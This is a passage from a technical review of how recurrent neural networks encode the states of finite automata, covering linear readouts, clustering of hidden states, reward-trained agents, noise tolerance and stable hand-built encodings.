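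With tanh units or gates, different discrete states still need different hidden states, but the scores after a nonempty suffix are smooth, so their boundaries can curve. A piecewise linear boundary can still separate any finite sample of hidden states, but it no longer comes from the network's scores. In Bollig's notes, questions about a feed-forward ReLU network translate into linear arithmetic over the real numbers, which an algorithm can decide. The same questions about networks with sigmoid or tanh units need real arithmetic with the exponential function, and Bollig describes the decidability of that theory as unknown.

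Elman networks with ReLU units have the strongest guarantee in the general sense, but of the four network types that Muškardin and colleagues trained, they gave the most ambiguous results on average, even with logistic regression, a linear readout.

### Agents that learn from reward

Reinforcement learning can be used to study what happens when behaviour falls well short of correct. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained agents to steer a hidden automaton into an accepting state. At each step, the agent chose the next symbol with probability one half, and otherwise the environment drew one at random. The agent saw the symbols, the time remaining and whether it controlled the current step, but never the automaton's state. It received a reward of 1 if the final state was accepting and 0 otherwise.

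Allchin knew the automaton and could therefore compute the best achievable success rate by working backwards from the last step. For parity it is 75%, because an agent that controls the last symbol can always make the number of 1s even, and when the environment draws that symbol, the agent succeeds half the time. Random play succeeds in 50% of episodes, or 0.67 of the optimum. To reach the optimum, an agent must choose different last symbols under the same input conditions depending on whether the count of 1s is even or odd, so its hidden states must differ between the two cases.

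Most of the agents were GRUs with 128 hidden units, which Allchin trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. A linear readout then tried to identify the automaton's state from the agent's internal features in new episodes. Allchin scored it by

recovery = (a − m)/(1 − m),

where a is the readout's accuracy and m is the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent state. An automaton failed the test if its average recovery over five training runs was below 0.5.

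To check that the architecture could hold the state, Allchin also trained GRUs directly on the state labels. They predicted the state with accuracy 1.00, even on strings four times as long as those in training. When the readout fails on the reward-trained agents, the cause is therefore what they learned, not a limit of the architecture.

The main test used 153 randomly generated automata with three to seven states. In 103 of them, every symbol permutes the states, so two different states never merge after the same input. Tomita 5 has this property, since reading a 0 or a 1 always flips one of the two parities. The results differed sharply between these permutation automata and the rest:

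| Automata | Number | Failed the readout test | Passed, reward below 85% of optimum | Passed, reward at least 85% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

Allchin deliberately included many hard-to-steer permutation automata, which make up only about 1% of suitable random automata. The table is therefore useful for comparing the two groups, but not for estimating how often agents fail in general.

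Of the 106 automata that failed the readout test, only two had agents that earned at least 85% of the best achievable reward, and the median was 48%. We would expect this from the argument from correct behaviour. The two exceptions do not contradict it, because an agent can earn 85% of the optimum without distinguishing every pair of states, and some pairs can still be distinguishable when recovery is below 0.5.

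The failures could have come from the readout, since a linear readout can fail to identify a state that occupies several separate regions. Allchin repeated the test with a small nonlinear network as the readout, and 103 of the 106 failures remained. Changing the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 or 0.7 changed the number of failures to 86 or 116, but most were still permutation automata. Ten of the 153 automata contained equivalent reachable states, which a correct network need not separate. Merging all states with the same optimal play, including these, changed none of the classifications.

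Allchin tentatively suggests that reward provides too little information about early actions in permutation automata. In parity, a single random symbol later in the episode makes even and odd equally likely, so the final reward no longer depends on what the agent did before that symbol. With A2C, a weaker training algorithm, the agent played parity no better than random even after five times the usual training, and its readout stayed close to guessing. On a three-state counter, the same extra training raised reward from 0.51 to 0.95 of the optimum, and the readout's advantage over guessing rose from 2 to 34 percentage points.

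The readout can also succeed when agents perform poorly. In a task that rewarded strings ending in 1000, it beat guessing by 62 percentage points, although the agents earned only 41% of the best achievable reward. The state in that task depends only on the last four symbols, so the readout may succeed on a network that retains its recent inputs, even if the network has not learned to act on them.

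## Separable regions and clusters in trained networks

Correct answers do not guarantee that each state occupies a single convex region, so researchers have to measure how often trained networks have this property. Muškardin and colleagues did so, mainly as a step towards testing what they call the clustering hypothesis, which holds that a trained network's hidden states form clusters whose members are similar in meaning. Several methods for analysing recurrent networks depend on this hypothesis because it lets them use clusters as discrete states when the correct automaton is unknown. The study's most useful result is that linear readouts separated the states perfectly in most networks, while clustering with one cluster per state almost never did.

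### The languages and the networks

Five of the 59 languages came from earlier work: Tomita 3, 5 and 7, a model of a server for the messaging protocol MQTT, and a regular expression that Michalenko and colleagues used. Muškardin and colleagues randomly generated the rest, which were 30 DFAs with five or ten states and two, four or six symbols, and 24 Moore machines with eight or twelve states.

They trained 24 networks for each language, two for every combination of four types (Elman with tanh, Elman with ReLU, LSTM and GRU) and three sizes. The sizes were based on the number of transitions in the automaton, which is the number of states times the number of symbols. A network had one layer with one unit per transition, one layer with 1.5 units per transition, or two layers with one unit per transition in each. Tomita 5 has eight transitions, so its smallest networks had eight units.

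The training data for each language consisted of 50,000 random words of 1 to 15 symbols. Training was meant to continue until the network classified 2,000 separate validation words perfectly for three passes in a row. The same 2,000 words then supplied the roughly 10,000 hidden states per network. The researchers kept the 1,350 of 1,416 networks that reached at least 80% accuracy on a further set of words. This cutoff is lenient for some languages. For Tomita 5, a network that rejected everything would correctly classify 77% of random strings of 1 to 15 symbols, if every length were equally likely.

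### Scoring a cluster by its mixture of states

To compare clusters with automaton states, Muškardin and colleagues defined an ambiguity score based on entropy. Let n_k be the number of hidden states in cluster k, and n_{q,k} the number of those with the label q. The ambiguity of the cluster is

amb(k) = −Σ_q (n_{q,k}/n_k) log_{|Q|}(n_{q,k}/n_k),

where |Q| is the number of states in the minimal automaton. The score is 0 if all members of the cluster have the same label, and 1 if all |Q| labels are equally common. The score for a whole clustering is either the plain average over clusters or an average weighted by cluster size.

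Suppose we have 100 hidden states from a Tomita 5 network, so |Q| = 4. One cluster contains 80 of them, 40 labelled OE and 40 labelled EO, so its ambiguity is −log₄(½) = 0.5. The other 20 are in four clusters of five, each with a single label, so those clusters have an ambiguity of 0. The plain average over the five clusters is 0.5/5 = 0.1. The average weighted by cluster size is 0.5 × 80/100 = 0.4, which better reflects that most of the hidden states are in a mixed cluster.

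A cluster with one member always scores 0, so giving every hidden state its own cluster yields a perfect score. Aware of this, Muškardin and colleagues considered normalised mutual information, a common measure that depends on the number of clusters. But it can rank a perfect clustering with a few extra clusters below one with fewer clusters that mixes states, so they preferred to report the number of clusters separately.

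They scored the linear readouts in the same way, treating all hidden states assigned to one automaton state as a cluster. Zero ambiguity then means that the readout made no errors. (Strictly, a readout that consistently swapped two states would also score zero, but fitting to the labels makes that very unlikely.)

### How often the states separated

| Method | Networks with zero ambiguity, of 1,350 | Average number of clusters |
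| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 1,235 | one region per state |
| LDA | 1,003 | one region per state |
| k-means, \|Q\| clusters | 49 | 8.5 |
| k-means, 2\|Q\| clusters | 209 | 16 |
| k-means, 4\|Q\| clusters | 432 | 33 |
| k-means, 8\|Q\| clusters | 783 | 67 |
| DBSCAN, radius 1.5 | 639 | 99 |
| OPTICS | 16 | 156 |
| Mean shift, ½ of estimated bandwidth | 373 | 37 |
| Mean shift, ¼ of estimated bandwidth | 1,296 | 136 |
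| Mean shift, ⅛ of estimated bandwidth | 1,331 | 391 |

Logistic regression separated the states perfectly in 91% of the networks and LDA in 74%, so in at least 232 networks LDA failed to find a separating linear readout that existed. The 91% is probably also a little below the true share of networks with linearly separable states, because the researchers used scikit-learn's version of logistic regression, which penalises large weights by default.

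The counts are more reliable than the average scores. The main text gives mean weighted ambiguities of 0.0009 for LDA and 0.0004 for logistic regression, but the appendix gives 0.009 and 0.004. The main text's figures cannot be right. If no score exceeds M, the mean squared score is at most M times the mean, so the mean is at least the variance divided by M. For logistic regression, the reported standard deviation of 0.039 and maximum of 0.935 imply a mean of at least about 0.0016. If the appendix's mean of 0.004 is correct, the 115 networks that logistic regression did not separate perfectly had an average ambiguity of about 0.05. Most of these failures must have been slight, although the readout was almost useless in the worst network.

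GRUs gave the best results. Both linear methods were perfect in 278 of 313 GRUs, which the paper reports as 88%. LDA was perfect in at most 70% of the other three types combined. Selection may explain part of this lead. The design called for 354 GRUs, so if 313 is the number that passed the accuracy cutoff, 41 of the 66 networks the researchers dropped were GRUs, and the remaining GRUs were more heavily selected than the other types.

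Muškardin and colleagues suggest that Elman networks with ReLU units had the worst results because ReLU outputs have no upper limit, while tanh outputs tend to gather near −1 and 1. This explanation is plausible for the clusters. Suppose we multiply the weights and the constant term feeding one ReLU unit by 100, and divide the weights on its outgoing connections by 100. The unit's value becomes 100 times larger, but the network gives the same answers, because ReLU(100x) = 100 ReLU(x). Linearly separable states remain linearly separable, but the distances between hidden states change, so the clusters may be completely different. It is less clear why unbounded values would make a linear readout perform worse, unless the penalty on large weights is responsible.

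### What the clustering counts measure

In at least 1,186 networks, logistic regression separated the states perfectly and k-means with one cluster per state did not. The count of 49 successes for k-means may be too generous. Muškardin and colleagues also report 42 perfect clusterings with |Q| − 1 clusters, which is impossible if all |Q| states occur in the sample, because some cluster would have to contain two of them. Some samples probably lacked a state, so k-means with |Q| clusters used one more cluster than there were states in those samples.

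K-means improved steadily with more clusters. With eight clusters per state, it gave 783 perfect results (58%) and a mean weighted ambiguity of 0.018, though the worst network scored 0.67. At least three quarters of the GRUs had a perfect result at this setting.

Mean shift appears to beat even the linear readouts, which use the labels, but it does so with many more clusters than there are states. The method looks for peaks in the density of the points, averaging over a neighbourhood whose width is set by the bandwidth. With the bandwidth that scikit-learn estimated, it usually put everything into one or two clusters. At an eighth of that bandwidth it was perfect in 1,331 networks, with an average of 391 clusters. The researchers had run it on only a quarter of each sample to save time, so each cluster held about six hidden states on average, and in the extreme case there were 1,448 clusters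 for roughly 2,500 hidden states. They concede that high accuracy is trivial when clusters hardly group anything. Correct behaviour alone can also produce high accuracy, because confident correct answers guarantee a minimum distance between states, and any cluster smaller than that distance contains only one state. The result at a quarter of the estimated bandwidth is more interesting, since 1,296 networks were still perfect with about 18 hidden states per cluster on average, although there were still around 16 clusters for every state.

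The very low count for OPTICS may be an artefact of the scoring. OPTICS and the related DBSCAN build clusters where points are dense, and scikit-learn gives all the leftover points the same label, "noise". The average OPTICS result had 156 clusters with a mean ambiguity of 0.006, for a total of about 0.9. One thoroughly mixed cluster could produce that total, and given the weighted score of 0.134, it would contain about a seventh of the hidden states. If the researchers counted the noise points as a cluster, which would explain these figures, the genuine OPTICS clusters were nearly all pure.

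### Why there may be a cluster for every transition

Muškardin and colleagues had a reason to try more clusters than states. They describe how to build an Elman network by hand from any DFA, and this network has |Q|·|Σ| clusters, where |Σ| is the number of symbols. It has one tanh unit for each transition, or pair of a state and a symbol. After every step, the unit for the transition just taken is close to 1 and the others are close to −1. The network has a unit for each transition because a single-layer Elman network with one unit per state cannot implement every automaton.

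The update works as follows, with H a positive constant:

1. The recurrent weights look up where the last transition led. They add H to every unit for a transition that leaves this state and subtract H from all the other units.
2. The input weights subtract H from every unit whose symbol is not the one the network has just read.
3. A constant term subtracts H/2 from every unit.

Only the unit with both the right state and the right symbol is positive, at H/2, and all the others are at −H/2 or below. The tanh function is nearly flat far from zero (its saturated range), so a large H drives the values towards 1 and −1 and removes most of any small error from the previous step. The clusters therefore stay tight however long the string is.

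In Tomita 5, the automaton can enter OE either from EE by reading 0 or from OO by reading 1. The hand-built network has a separate cluster for each transition, so each of the four states has two clusters, making eight in total. All pairs of cluster centres are the same distance apart, because any two centres differ in exactly two coordinates. If the eight clusters are equally large and very tight, the quantity that k-means minimises has the same value for all 1,701 ways of combining them into four groups. Only one of these groupings matches the automaton's states, and it can't be identified from the distances.

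A linear readout has no such difficulty. If each state's score is the sum of the two units for transitions into it, the correct state scores about 1 − 1 = 0 and the others score about −2. However, the readout's success shows nothing beyond the purity of each cluster, because eight such clusters in eight dimensions are in general position, so a linear readout could fit any labels to them. The same may be true of some of the trained networks, since they all had at least one unit per transition.

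To find out what training does near this solution, the researchers built such networks for the DFAs, added random noise to the weights and trained them again. They used three combinations of saturation and noise, and kept the 95 networks that reached 100% accuracy. Logistic regression was perfect in 92 of them and LDA in 88. K-means was perfect in only four with one cluster per state, but in 90 with six per state. (For mean shift at the smallest bandwidth, one table has 74 perfect results and another has 94 out of 94. Only the second fits the maximum ambiguity of zero reported beside it.)

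The number of clusters is more informative. At half the estimated bandwidth, mean shift found an average of 24 clusters in the retrained networks and never more than 60, and 85 of the clusterings were perfect. The DFAs have about 28 transitions on average and the largest have 60, so the retrained networks seem to have kept roughly one cluster per transition. This shows that training can preserve such an arrangement, but not that training would find it. At a quarter of the bandwidth, mean shift found 25 clusters in the retrained networks and 136 in the networks trained from scratch, whose automata were of similar size. The hidden states of ordinary trained networks therefore probably reflect more of the past than just the last transition, as did the subgroups that Cleeremans and colleagues saw in 1989.

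### Why training leaves redundant clusters

A theory of training suggests that the extra clusters may be states that have not yet merged. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network with 100 ReLU units on parity, using all strings of up to ten symbols. They extracted an automaton from the network by treating strings that produced the same hidden state as reaching the same automaton state. Early in training, this automaton grew into a tree with a separate state for every string. Later, states merged until the automaton was finite, and at that point the network began to classify strings of any length correctly.

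The merging comes from continuity. Suppose two histories should have the same answers from now on, and the network already answers correctly after one of them. Moving the other hidden state closer to the correct one will then tend to reduce the error, since nearby hidden states give similar outputs. In a simplified model of two nearby hidden states, van Rossem and Saxe derive two conditions for a complete merger. The correct answers must agree for every continuation in the training data, and

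C < N·G^(n − m).

N is the number of continuations, m is the length of the shorter history, and n is the length of the shortest continuation. C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. G measures how much the network shrinks distances at each step before training, and it is less than 1 when the initial weights are small. In that case, a larger m makes the right-hand side larger, so long histories can merge while short ones with the same future stay apart.

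All 103,460 pairs of strings whose hidden states merged agreed on every future output. Many other pairs that agreed never merged, including some that were long enough to merge, perhaps because their hidden states never came close together during training. The final automaton had far more states than the two that parity requires, but standard minimisation reduced it to two. The researchers report similar results for randomly generated automata and for tanh units. With too little data or large initial weights, the network still fitted its training strings, but its states did not merge and it did no better than chance on strings of length 100.

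On this account, gradient descent should normally leave several clusters per state, and the number depends on the initial weights and the amount of data. The model covers only pairs of nearby hidden states during training, so it can't predict the 16 clusters per state found with mean shift. It does explain why running k-means with exactly |Q| clusters is a poor test of whether a network has learned the automaton.

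### Separable states without matching clusters

The extra clusters are harmless if each contains only one state, but other mismatches are worse. Suppose hidden states are spread evenly over a rectangle ten units wide and one unit high, with one automaton state in the upper half and another in the lower half. A horizontal line separates them perfectly. A density-based method would find a single cluster because there is no gap between the states. K-means with two clusters would split the rectangle into left and right halves, each with equal numbers of both states, so knowing the cluster would not help identify the state. K-means would find the right boundary if the vertical coordinate were stretched by a factor of twenty, while a linear readout could separate the states with or without the stretching.

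Clear clusters can also cross the boundary between automaton states. Suppose an automaton tracks the parity of the 1s in a string, and a network's hidden states form two round clouds far apart, one for strings that end in 0 and one for strings that end in 1. Within each cloud, the vectors for one parity are in the upper half and the vectors for the other are in the lower half. Any reasonable clustering method would find the two clouds, each of which contains both automaton states. Using four clusters might not help, because k-means can split a round cloud along any diameter with the same squared error. A network could well have this arrangement if the last symbol had a large effect on the hidden state and parity had a small one.

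Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, wanted to build transducers (automata that also write output as they read) for real language tasks, such as producing the inflected forms of words. They trained Elman networks on these tasks, grouped the hidden states with k-means and turned each cluster into a state. Some clusters were mixed, in that the same input symbol led to different outputs or different next clusters. When such conflicts were frequent enough, they split the cluster with a support vector machine or logistic regression, which separated hidden states that k-means had grouped together by distance. DBSCAN and OPTICS offered no clear advantage over k-means.

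For Cebuano, the transducer that Ginn and colleagues extracted was correct on 86.5% of unseen test items, the same share as one that an expert had written by hand, but it had 280 states and the expert's had 30. Unlike the surplus states in the parity network, the 280 states are not copies that a standard procedure could merge, because Ginn and colleagues had already minimised the transducer. The states must differ in some output, perhaps on inputs that the test did not include. Muškardin and colleagues, by contrast, extracted automata from some of their perfect clusterings, including one for Tomita 5 with 4|Q| clusters, and found that these reduced to the correct minimal automaton.

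### Weaknesses in the design

The paper describes no held-out data for the linear readouts, so the researchers apparently scored each readout on the same hidden states they used to fit it. Cover's theorem rules out crude overfitting, but showing that one sample is separable is still a weaker result than showing that a readout works on new strings, which the experiment could easily have tested. The closest evidence in the paper is a remark that clustering ambiguity stays constant on strings of 100 to 200 symbols if the network remains accurate on them.

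The 1,350 networks are also not independent cases, since up to 24 were trained for each language. The 115 failures of logistic regression could be spread over all the languages or could nearly all come from five difficult ones, which would support different conclusions. Muškardin and colleagues have published their trained networks, result files and scripts, including an option to raise the accuracy cutoff, so others can check which is the case.

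Ambiguity fell during training as accuracy rose, with Spearman rank correlations of −0.87 for an Elman network, −0.96 for an LSTM and −0.90 for a GRU. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated. Transformers provide similar evidence, however. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that transformers trained on three regular languages learned two of them perfectly. On the third, their best accuracy was 98.3%, and the automaton's states were intermixed in the hidden vectors, so even a nonlinear readout could not identify them without error.

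More seriously, the paper reports no results for untrained networks, so we cannot tell how much of the 91% is due to training. Some separability may exist without training, since *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) describes recurrent layers with random, fixed weights whose hidden states form linearly separable patterns for different input sequences.

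## Regions that follow the automaton's transitions

An automaton has a rule for moving between its states, so a network that implements it must move its hidden state between regions by the same rule. If a linear readout makes no errors on a sample, as in 91% of the networks that Muškardin and colleagues trained, the network automatically meets this requirement on that sample. It may still fail on longer strings, or when slight noise disturbs the hidden state.

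### The transition condition

Let c be a readout, which assigns an automaton state to each hidden state. The transition condition for a hidden state h and a symbol σ is

c(r(h, σ)) = δ(c(h), σ).

On the left, we run the network for one step and then read out the state. On the right, we read out the state first and then apply the automaton's rule. In Tomita 5, if c assigns h to OE, it must assign r(h, 0) to EE and r(h, 1) to OO.

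Suppose the readout is correct after every prefix of every sampled string, including the empty prefix. If the automaton is in state qₜ when the network has hidden state hₜ, and the next symbol is σ, then

c(r(hₜ, σ)) = c(hₜ₊₁) = qₜ₊₁ = δ(qₜ, σ) = δ(c(hₜ), σ).

The condition therefore holds at every step in the sample, and checking it there would add nothing.

The converse also requires the readout to be correct at the start. If c(h₀) = q₀ and the condition holds at every step, the readout is correct throughout, by induction. Without this assumption, a readout can satisfy the condition and always be wrong. In Tomita 5, a readout that always gives the wrong parity for the number of 0s satisfies it, because reading a 0 flips both the readout's parity and the true parity. If an automaton has a state it can never leave, a readout can satisfy the condition by assigning every hidden state to that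 state, whatever the network does.

### Where the condition adds a test

When the readout is imperfect, the condition gives information that accuracy does not. A step can violate it only if the readout is wrong just before or just after the step, so a readout that misclassifies 5% of hidden states still satisfies it on at least about 90% of steps. The exact figure depends on how the errors are grouped. Suppose a readout for Tomita 5 makes ten errors on a string of 100 symbols, for an accuracy of 90%. If the errors are isolated, 20 steps violate the condition, one into each error and one out of it. If instead the network enters the wrong state ten symbols before the end and then follows the automaton's rule from there, only one step violates it.

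Longer strings are another test, because they produce hidden states that were not in the sample. A readout that is perfect on strings of up to 15 symbols may fail on strings of 200.

The strictest test also covers points that the network never visits. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* (DTRNN stands for discrete-time recurrent neural network) uses whole regions to define when a network behaves as a finite-state machine. Each state has its own region, with no overlap between regions. The initial hidden state must lie in the start state's region, and the network must give the correct output at every point in each region. For every symbol σ, the network must also send every point in the region for state q into the region for the next state, δ(q, σ).

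A network that meets this definition is correct on strings of every length, because its hidden state is always in the right region. A finite sample can't establish this. The regions don't have to fill the space, so the polyhedra of a linear readout may not meet the definition even when smaller regions inside them do. An algorithm can check the definition for a ReLU network and regions with flat sides, but someone has to find suitable regions first.

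### Transitions in networks for 500 languages

Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, measured how well imperfect readouts follow transitions. They generated about 500 random regular expressions, whose minimal automata had up to 14 states, and trained a recurrent network for each language on 1,000 strings, half of them in the language. They then fitted two linear readouts (logistic regression and a linear support vector machine) and two nonlinear ones (a support vector machine with a curved boundary and a small neural network) to the minimal automaton's states.

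The nonlinear readouts were no more accurate than the linear ones, to within statistical error. Accuracy fell as the automata grew, for all the readouts alike, and Michalenko and colleagues describe it as "in general not very high". They therefore asked whether the networks had kept a simplified version of the automaton, in which some states are merged into "superstates". Three measures describe such a simplification:

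- Coarseness is the number of merges, each of which joins two states or superstates. A six-state automaton with two merges has four states left.
- Decoding accuracy is the share of steps at which the readout gives the right state or superstate, averaged over strings.
- Transitional accuracy is the share of steps that satisfy the transition condition after merging. It applies the minimal automaton's rule to the state read out before the step, and checks whether the result falls in the same superstate as the readout after the step.

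Merging states always makes decoding easier, and once only one state is left, decoding and transitional accuracy are both 100%. The researchers chose merges greedily, each time joining the pair of states that gave the highest decoding accuracy. This took fewer merges than random merging to reach 90% decoding accuracy. Transitional accuracy was also high after relatively few merges, but this is weaker support than it seems, because good decoding before and after a step already guarantees most of it.

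A superstate does not always determine the next state. If we merge OE and EO in Tomita 5, reading a 0 can lead to either EE or OO, only one of which accepts. Michalenko and colleagues therefore treat the merged machine as a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states and accepts a string if any path leads to acceptance. The merged machine accepts every string in the original language and possibly others. Different states of a minimal automaton need different hidden states, so a network that gave OE and EO the same hidden states could not solve Tomita 5. More generally, the states merged into a superstate can share the same hidden states only in a network that misclassifies some strings.

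### What the superstates may reflect

One of the paper's examples suggests where such mistakes could come from. The language consists of strings with an optional block of three or more digits from 4 to 6, then a single 3, then one or more digits from 4 to 6. Two of its automaton's six states loop on the digits 4 to 6. One is a rejecting state, reached after 444, and the other is an accepting state, reached after 34. The network's hidden states for these two states overlapped in a two-dimensional plot, and Michalenko and colleagues concluded that the network had abstracted them into a single state for the shared pattern.

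The training data offer a simpler explanation. The researchers made rejected strings by swapping characters in accepted ones or shuffling them, so every rejected string was a rearrangement of an accepted one. All accepted strings in this language contain exactly one 3, so all the training strings did too. In the first looping state, the rest of a training string always contained a 3, and in the second it never did. No continuation ever followed both states, so the network could fit its training data perfectly without distinguishing them. (For Tomita 5, this method could not have produced any rejected strings, because rearranging a string doesn't change how many 0s and 1s it has.)

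This may be part of the reason why Michalenko and colleagues recovered the minimal states less well than Muškardin and colleagues did in 2023, but the studies differed in several ways:

| | Michalenko and colleagues (2019) | Muškardin and colleagues (2023) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training strings per language | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Rejected examples | Rearranged accepted strings | Random words |
| Accuracy required of the network | A threshold, not stated | At least 80% |
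| Network size | Not stated | At least one unit per transition |
| Hidden states used for scoring | Test data | Apparently the same ones used for fitting |

The effects of training data, network accuracy and network size are untested. Scoring cannot be the whole explanation, because Michalenko and colleagues also fitted a nonlinear readout with more parameters than it needed, and it never reached zero error even on its own training data. Such a readout should be able to separate any finite sample in which no vector has two labels. Its failure suggests that some hidden states with different labels were identical or nearly so, and therefore that the networks were imperfect, although the readout's training may also have stopped too early.

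The 2019 study tested curved boundaries, and they did not help. Automaton size is also an unlikely explanation, since the 2023 automata had up to 12 states. Muškardin and colleagues included one of the 2019 regular expressions among their languages, so someone could train networks on that language with both kinds of data and compare the results.

### Two memories, one of them stable

A network can satisfy the transition condition exactly and still be unreliable. For example, a hidden state with a single coordinate h might store one bit as +1 or −1 while the network reads symbols that should leave the bit unchanged. The update could be h′ = h or h′ = tanh(2h). Without noise, a linear readout with its boundary at zero gives the right bit under either update for any number of steps. Both updates also pass the test for whole regions, since they keep positive numbers positive and negative numbers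 negative.

If each step adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the update h′ = h does not remove the errors, and their sum has a standard deviation of 0.05√n after n steps. After 400 steps the standard deviation is 1, and a memory that started at +1 has a 16% chance of being negative.

The other update pulls h back towards one of two fixed points, at about +0.96 and −0.96. Near them, each step reduces a deviation to about a sixth of its size, so the spread stays close to 0.05 for as long as the memory runs. If a large disturbance moves h to 0.30, the next four values without further noise are 0.54, 0.79, 0.92 and 0.95. Zero is also a fixed point, but it is unstable because small deviations from it double at each step.

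To guarantee stability against noise of limited size, the transition condition must also require every point that noise can reach from r(h, σ) to lie in the correct region. The update h′ = tanh(2h) meets this stronger condition with the regions h ≥ 0.44 and h ≤ −0.44, even if noise moves h by 0.26 in the worst direction at every step. Under h′ = h, no pair of regions can meet this condition, because repeated small pushes eventually carry a point across any boundary.

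### What tolerance of noise requires

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a recurrent network performing a finite-state computation must organise its state space to mimic the states of the minimal automaton. The theory assumes that noise affects the hidden state, as rounding errors do on any digital computer. According to the summary in *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, the network must have a separate closed region with a nonempty interior for each state. A state's region can contain every point from which the network would give the same outputs as the automaton started in that state.

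Closed regions include their edges, so if the hidden states are bounded, as they are with tanh units, two closed regions that don't overlap must be some distance apart. Tolerance of noise therefore guarantees a gap between states. But the regions need not be convex, or even connected, so Casey's theorem doesn't imply that a linear readout will work. A linear readout can also succeed on a network that doesn't tolerate noise.

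The theorem also constrains how the hidden state moves. If a symbol leaves the automaton in the same state, a network that reads it repeatedly must keep its hidden state in one region despite the noise. Tino, Horne and colleagues explain in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that Casey showed this region must contain an attractor, a set of points towards which nearby hidden states move. In their own experiments with small networks, such a symbol usually produced a single attracting point. When a symbol took the automaton round a cycle of several states, the network usually had an attracting orbit that visited the corresponding regions in turn.

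Casey also concluded that networks with noisy hidden states can perform only finite-state computations. The original proof was wrong, and *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (Casey, 1998) corrected it. Intuitively, each automaton state needs a region large enough to absorb the noise, and only finitely many such regions fit in a bounded space. For example, if a one-dimensional hidden state lies between −1 and 1 and noise can move it by up to 0.05 either way, each automaton state needs an interval at least 0.1 wide, so only about twenty fit.

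### A stable encoding of any automaton

Casey's result describes what a noise-tolerant network must be like, but not how to build one. *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) gives a method that works for every automaton. The network has one sigmoid unit per state, with values between 0 and 1, and one more unit for the answer. It is second-order, like the other networks from Giles's group, so each weight has a large effect only when the automaton is in a particular state and reads a particular symbol. It therefore needs only one unit per state, whereas the hand-built Elman network of Muškardin and colleagues needs one per transition.

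A single number H, the rule strength, sets all the weights. If a symbol takes the automaton from state j to state i, the weight for that symbol from unit j to unit i is +H. If the symbol makes the automaton leave state j, the weight from unit j to itself is −H, which switches that unit off. Every unit also has a constant term of −H/2.

Whether a unit keeps its value depends on repeated application of the function

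x′ = 1/(1 + exp(H(1 − 2x)/2)).

If we write y = 2x − 1, this becomes y′ = tanh(Hy/4), so the stable memory above is the case H = 8. When H is 4 or less, the only fixed point is x = ½, and the units gradually lose the difference between on and off. When H is above 4, x = ½ is unstable and there are two stable fixed points, which add up to 1. For H = 8 they are about 0.02 and 0.98.

A full network needs a larger H than a single unit, because many units that are nearly off can together noticeably affect another unit. Omlin and Giles tested this on a random minimal automaton with 100 states, using 1,000 strings of 1,000 symbols each. Performance was poor for small H, improved sharply as H rose from 5 to 6, and was perfect above 6.3.

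In an earlier technical report, Omlin and Giles calculated that H = 10.4 would guarantee correct answers for this automaton on strings of any length. They assumed that each unit that is off settles at the low fixed point of an isolated unit, although the combined signals from the other off units could push it above that point. The published paper instead derives its bounds from the worst case, in which every unit receives such signals from all the others.

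With a large enough H, the unit for the current state is always above ½ and the units for all other states are at or below ½. A linear readout therefore identifies the state for strings of any length by picking the largest unit. Omlin and Giles do not claim that training would find these weights.

### Drift on long strings

Networks that learn from examples are often less stable. Omlin and Giles report that such networks make more errors as test strings get longer, and attribute this to the internal representations of states becoming unstable. They cite *Learning Finite State Machines with Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks* (Zeng, Goodman and Smyth, 1993) for the same observation.

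Tino and colleagues worked out how this happened in a network with only two state units. The automaton had four states, A to D. The symbol b moved it one state along until it reached D, and the symbol a left its state unchanged. The trained network reproduced its training data perfectly, but the researchers found only two attractors under repeated a's, one for A and one for D.

The network imitated the other two loops by moving its hidden state slowly. A saddle point, which attracts hidden states along one direction and repels them along another, lay between the two attractors. After one or two b's, the hidden state was close to the line separating the two basins of attraction. As the network read a's, the hidden state moved first towards the saddle and only later away from it, so the output was right for a while. After enough a's, the hidden state ended up near A or D and the output was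 wrong. A network with three state units learned the same automaton with four attracting points, one for each loop.

On short strings, the hidden states of the two-unit network fell into four distinct regions with the right transitions between them. Tino and colleagues point out that one can extract the correct automaton from those regions, even though the network fails on longer strings. This may be why the automaton that Giles, Miller and colleagues extracted in 1991 made fewer errors than the networks it came from.

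### Training with noise

Adding noise during training can produce stable states. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, trained Elman networks with 20 tanh units on nine regular languages and on adding numbers digit by digit. At every step they added noise to each unit's input, equal to a random number multiplied by the unit's previous value. A saturated tanh unit, with a value near −1 or 1, passes on very little of this noise. A unit whose previous value is zero receives no noise, so the penalty on large weights could still switch off unneeded units.

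For Tomita 3, only four of the 20 units stayed active, with values close to −1 or 1, and the hidden states formed eight compact clusters. From any point in a cluster, a given symbol always led to the same next cluster. Treating the clusters as states and minimising the result gave the correct five-state automaton.

The researchers then tested points the network would not normally visit by starting it in a cluster, adding random noise to the hidden state and letting it read more symbols. Within a few steps the hidden state returned to the centre of the correct cluster, even when the noise had pushed some units outside the range from −1 to 1. This is much stronger evidence of finite-state behaviour than a perfect readout on ordinary strings, because it also tests the space around the visited points.

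The training and ordinary test strings had at most 100 symbols. On strings of a million symbols, the noise-trained networks made no errors on Tomita 3 or on a task that required them to remember the first symbol. A standard LSTM began to fail on Tomita 3 after about 300,000 symbols, and much earlier on the other task. The LSTM also had a different architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of noise. The separate test with disturbed hidden states does not depend on this comparison.

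### States that merge during training

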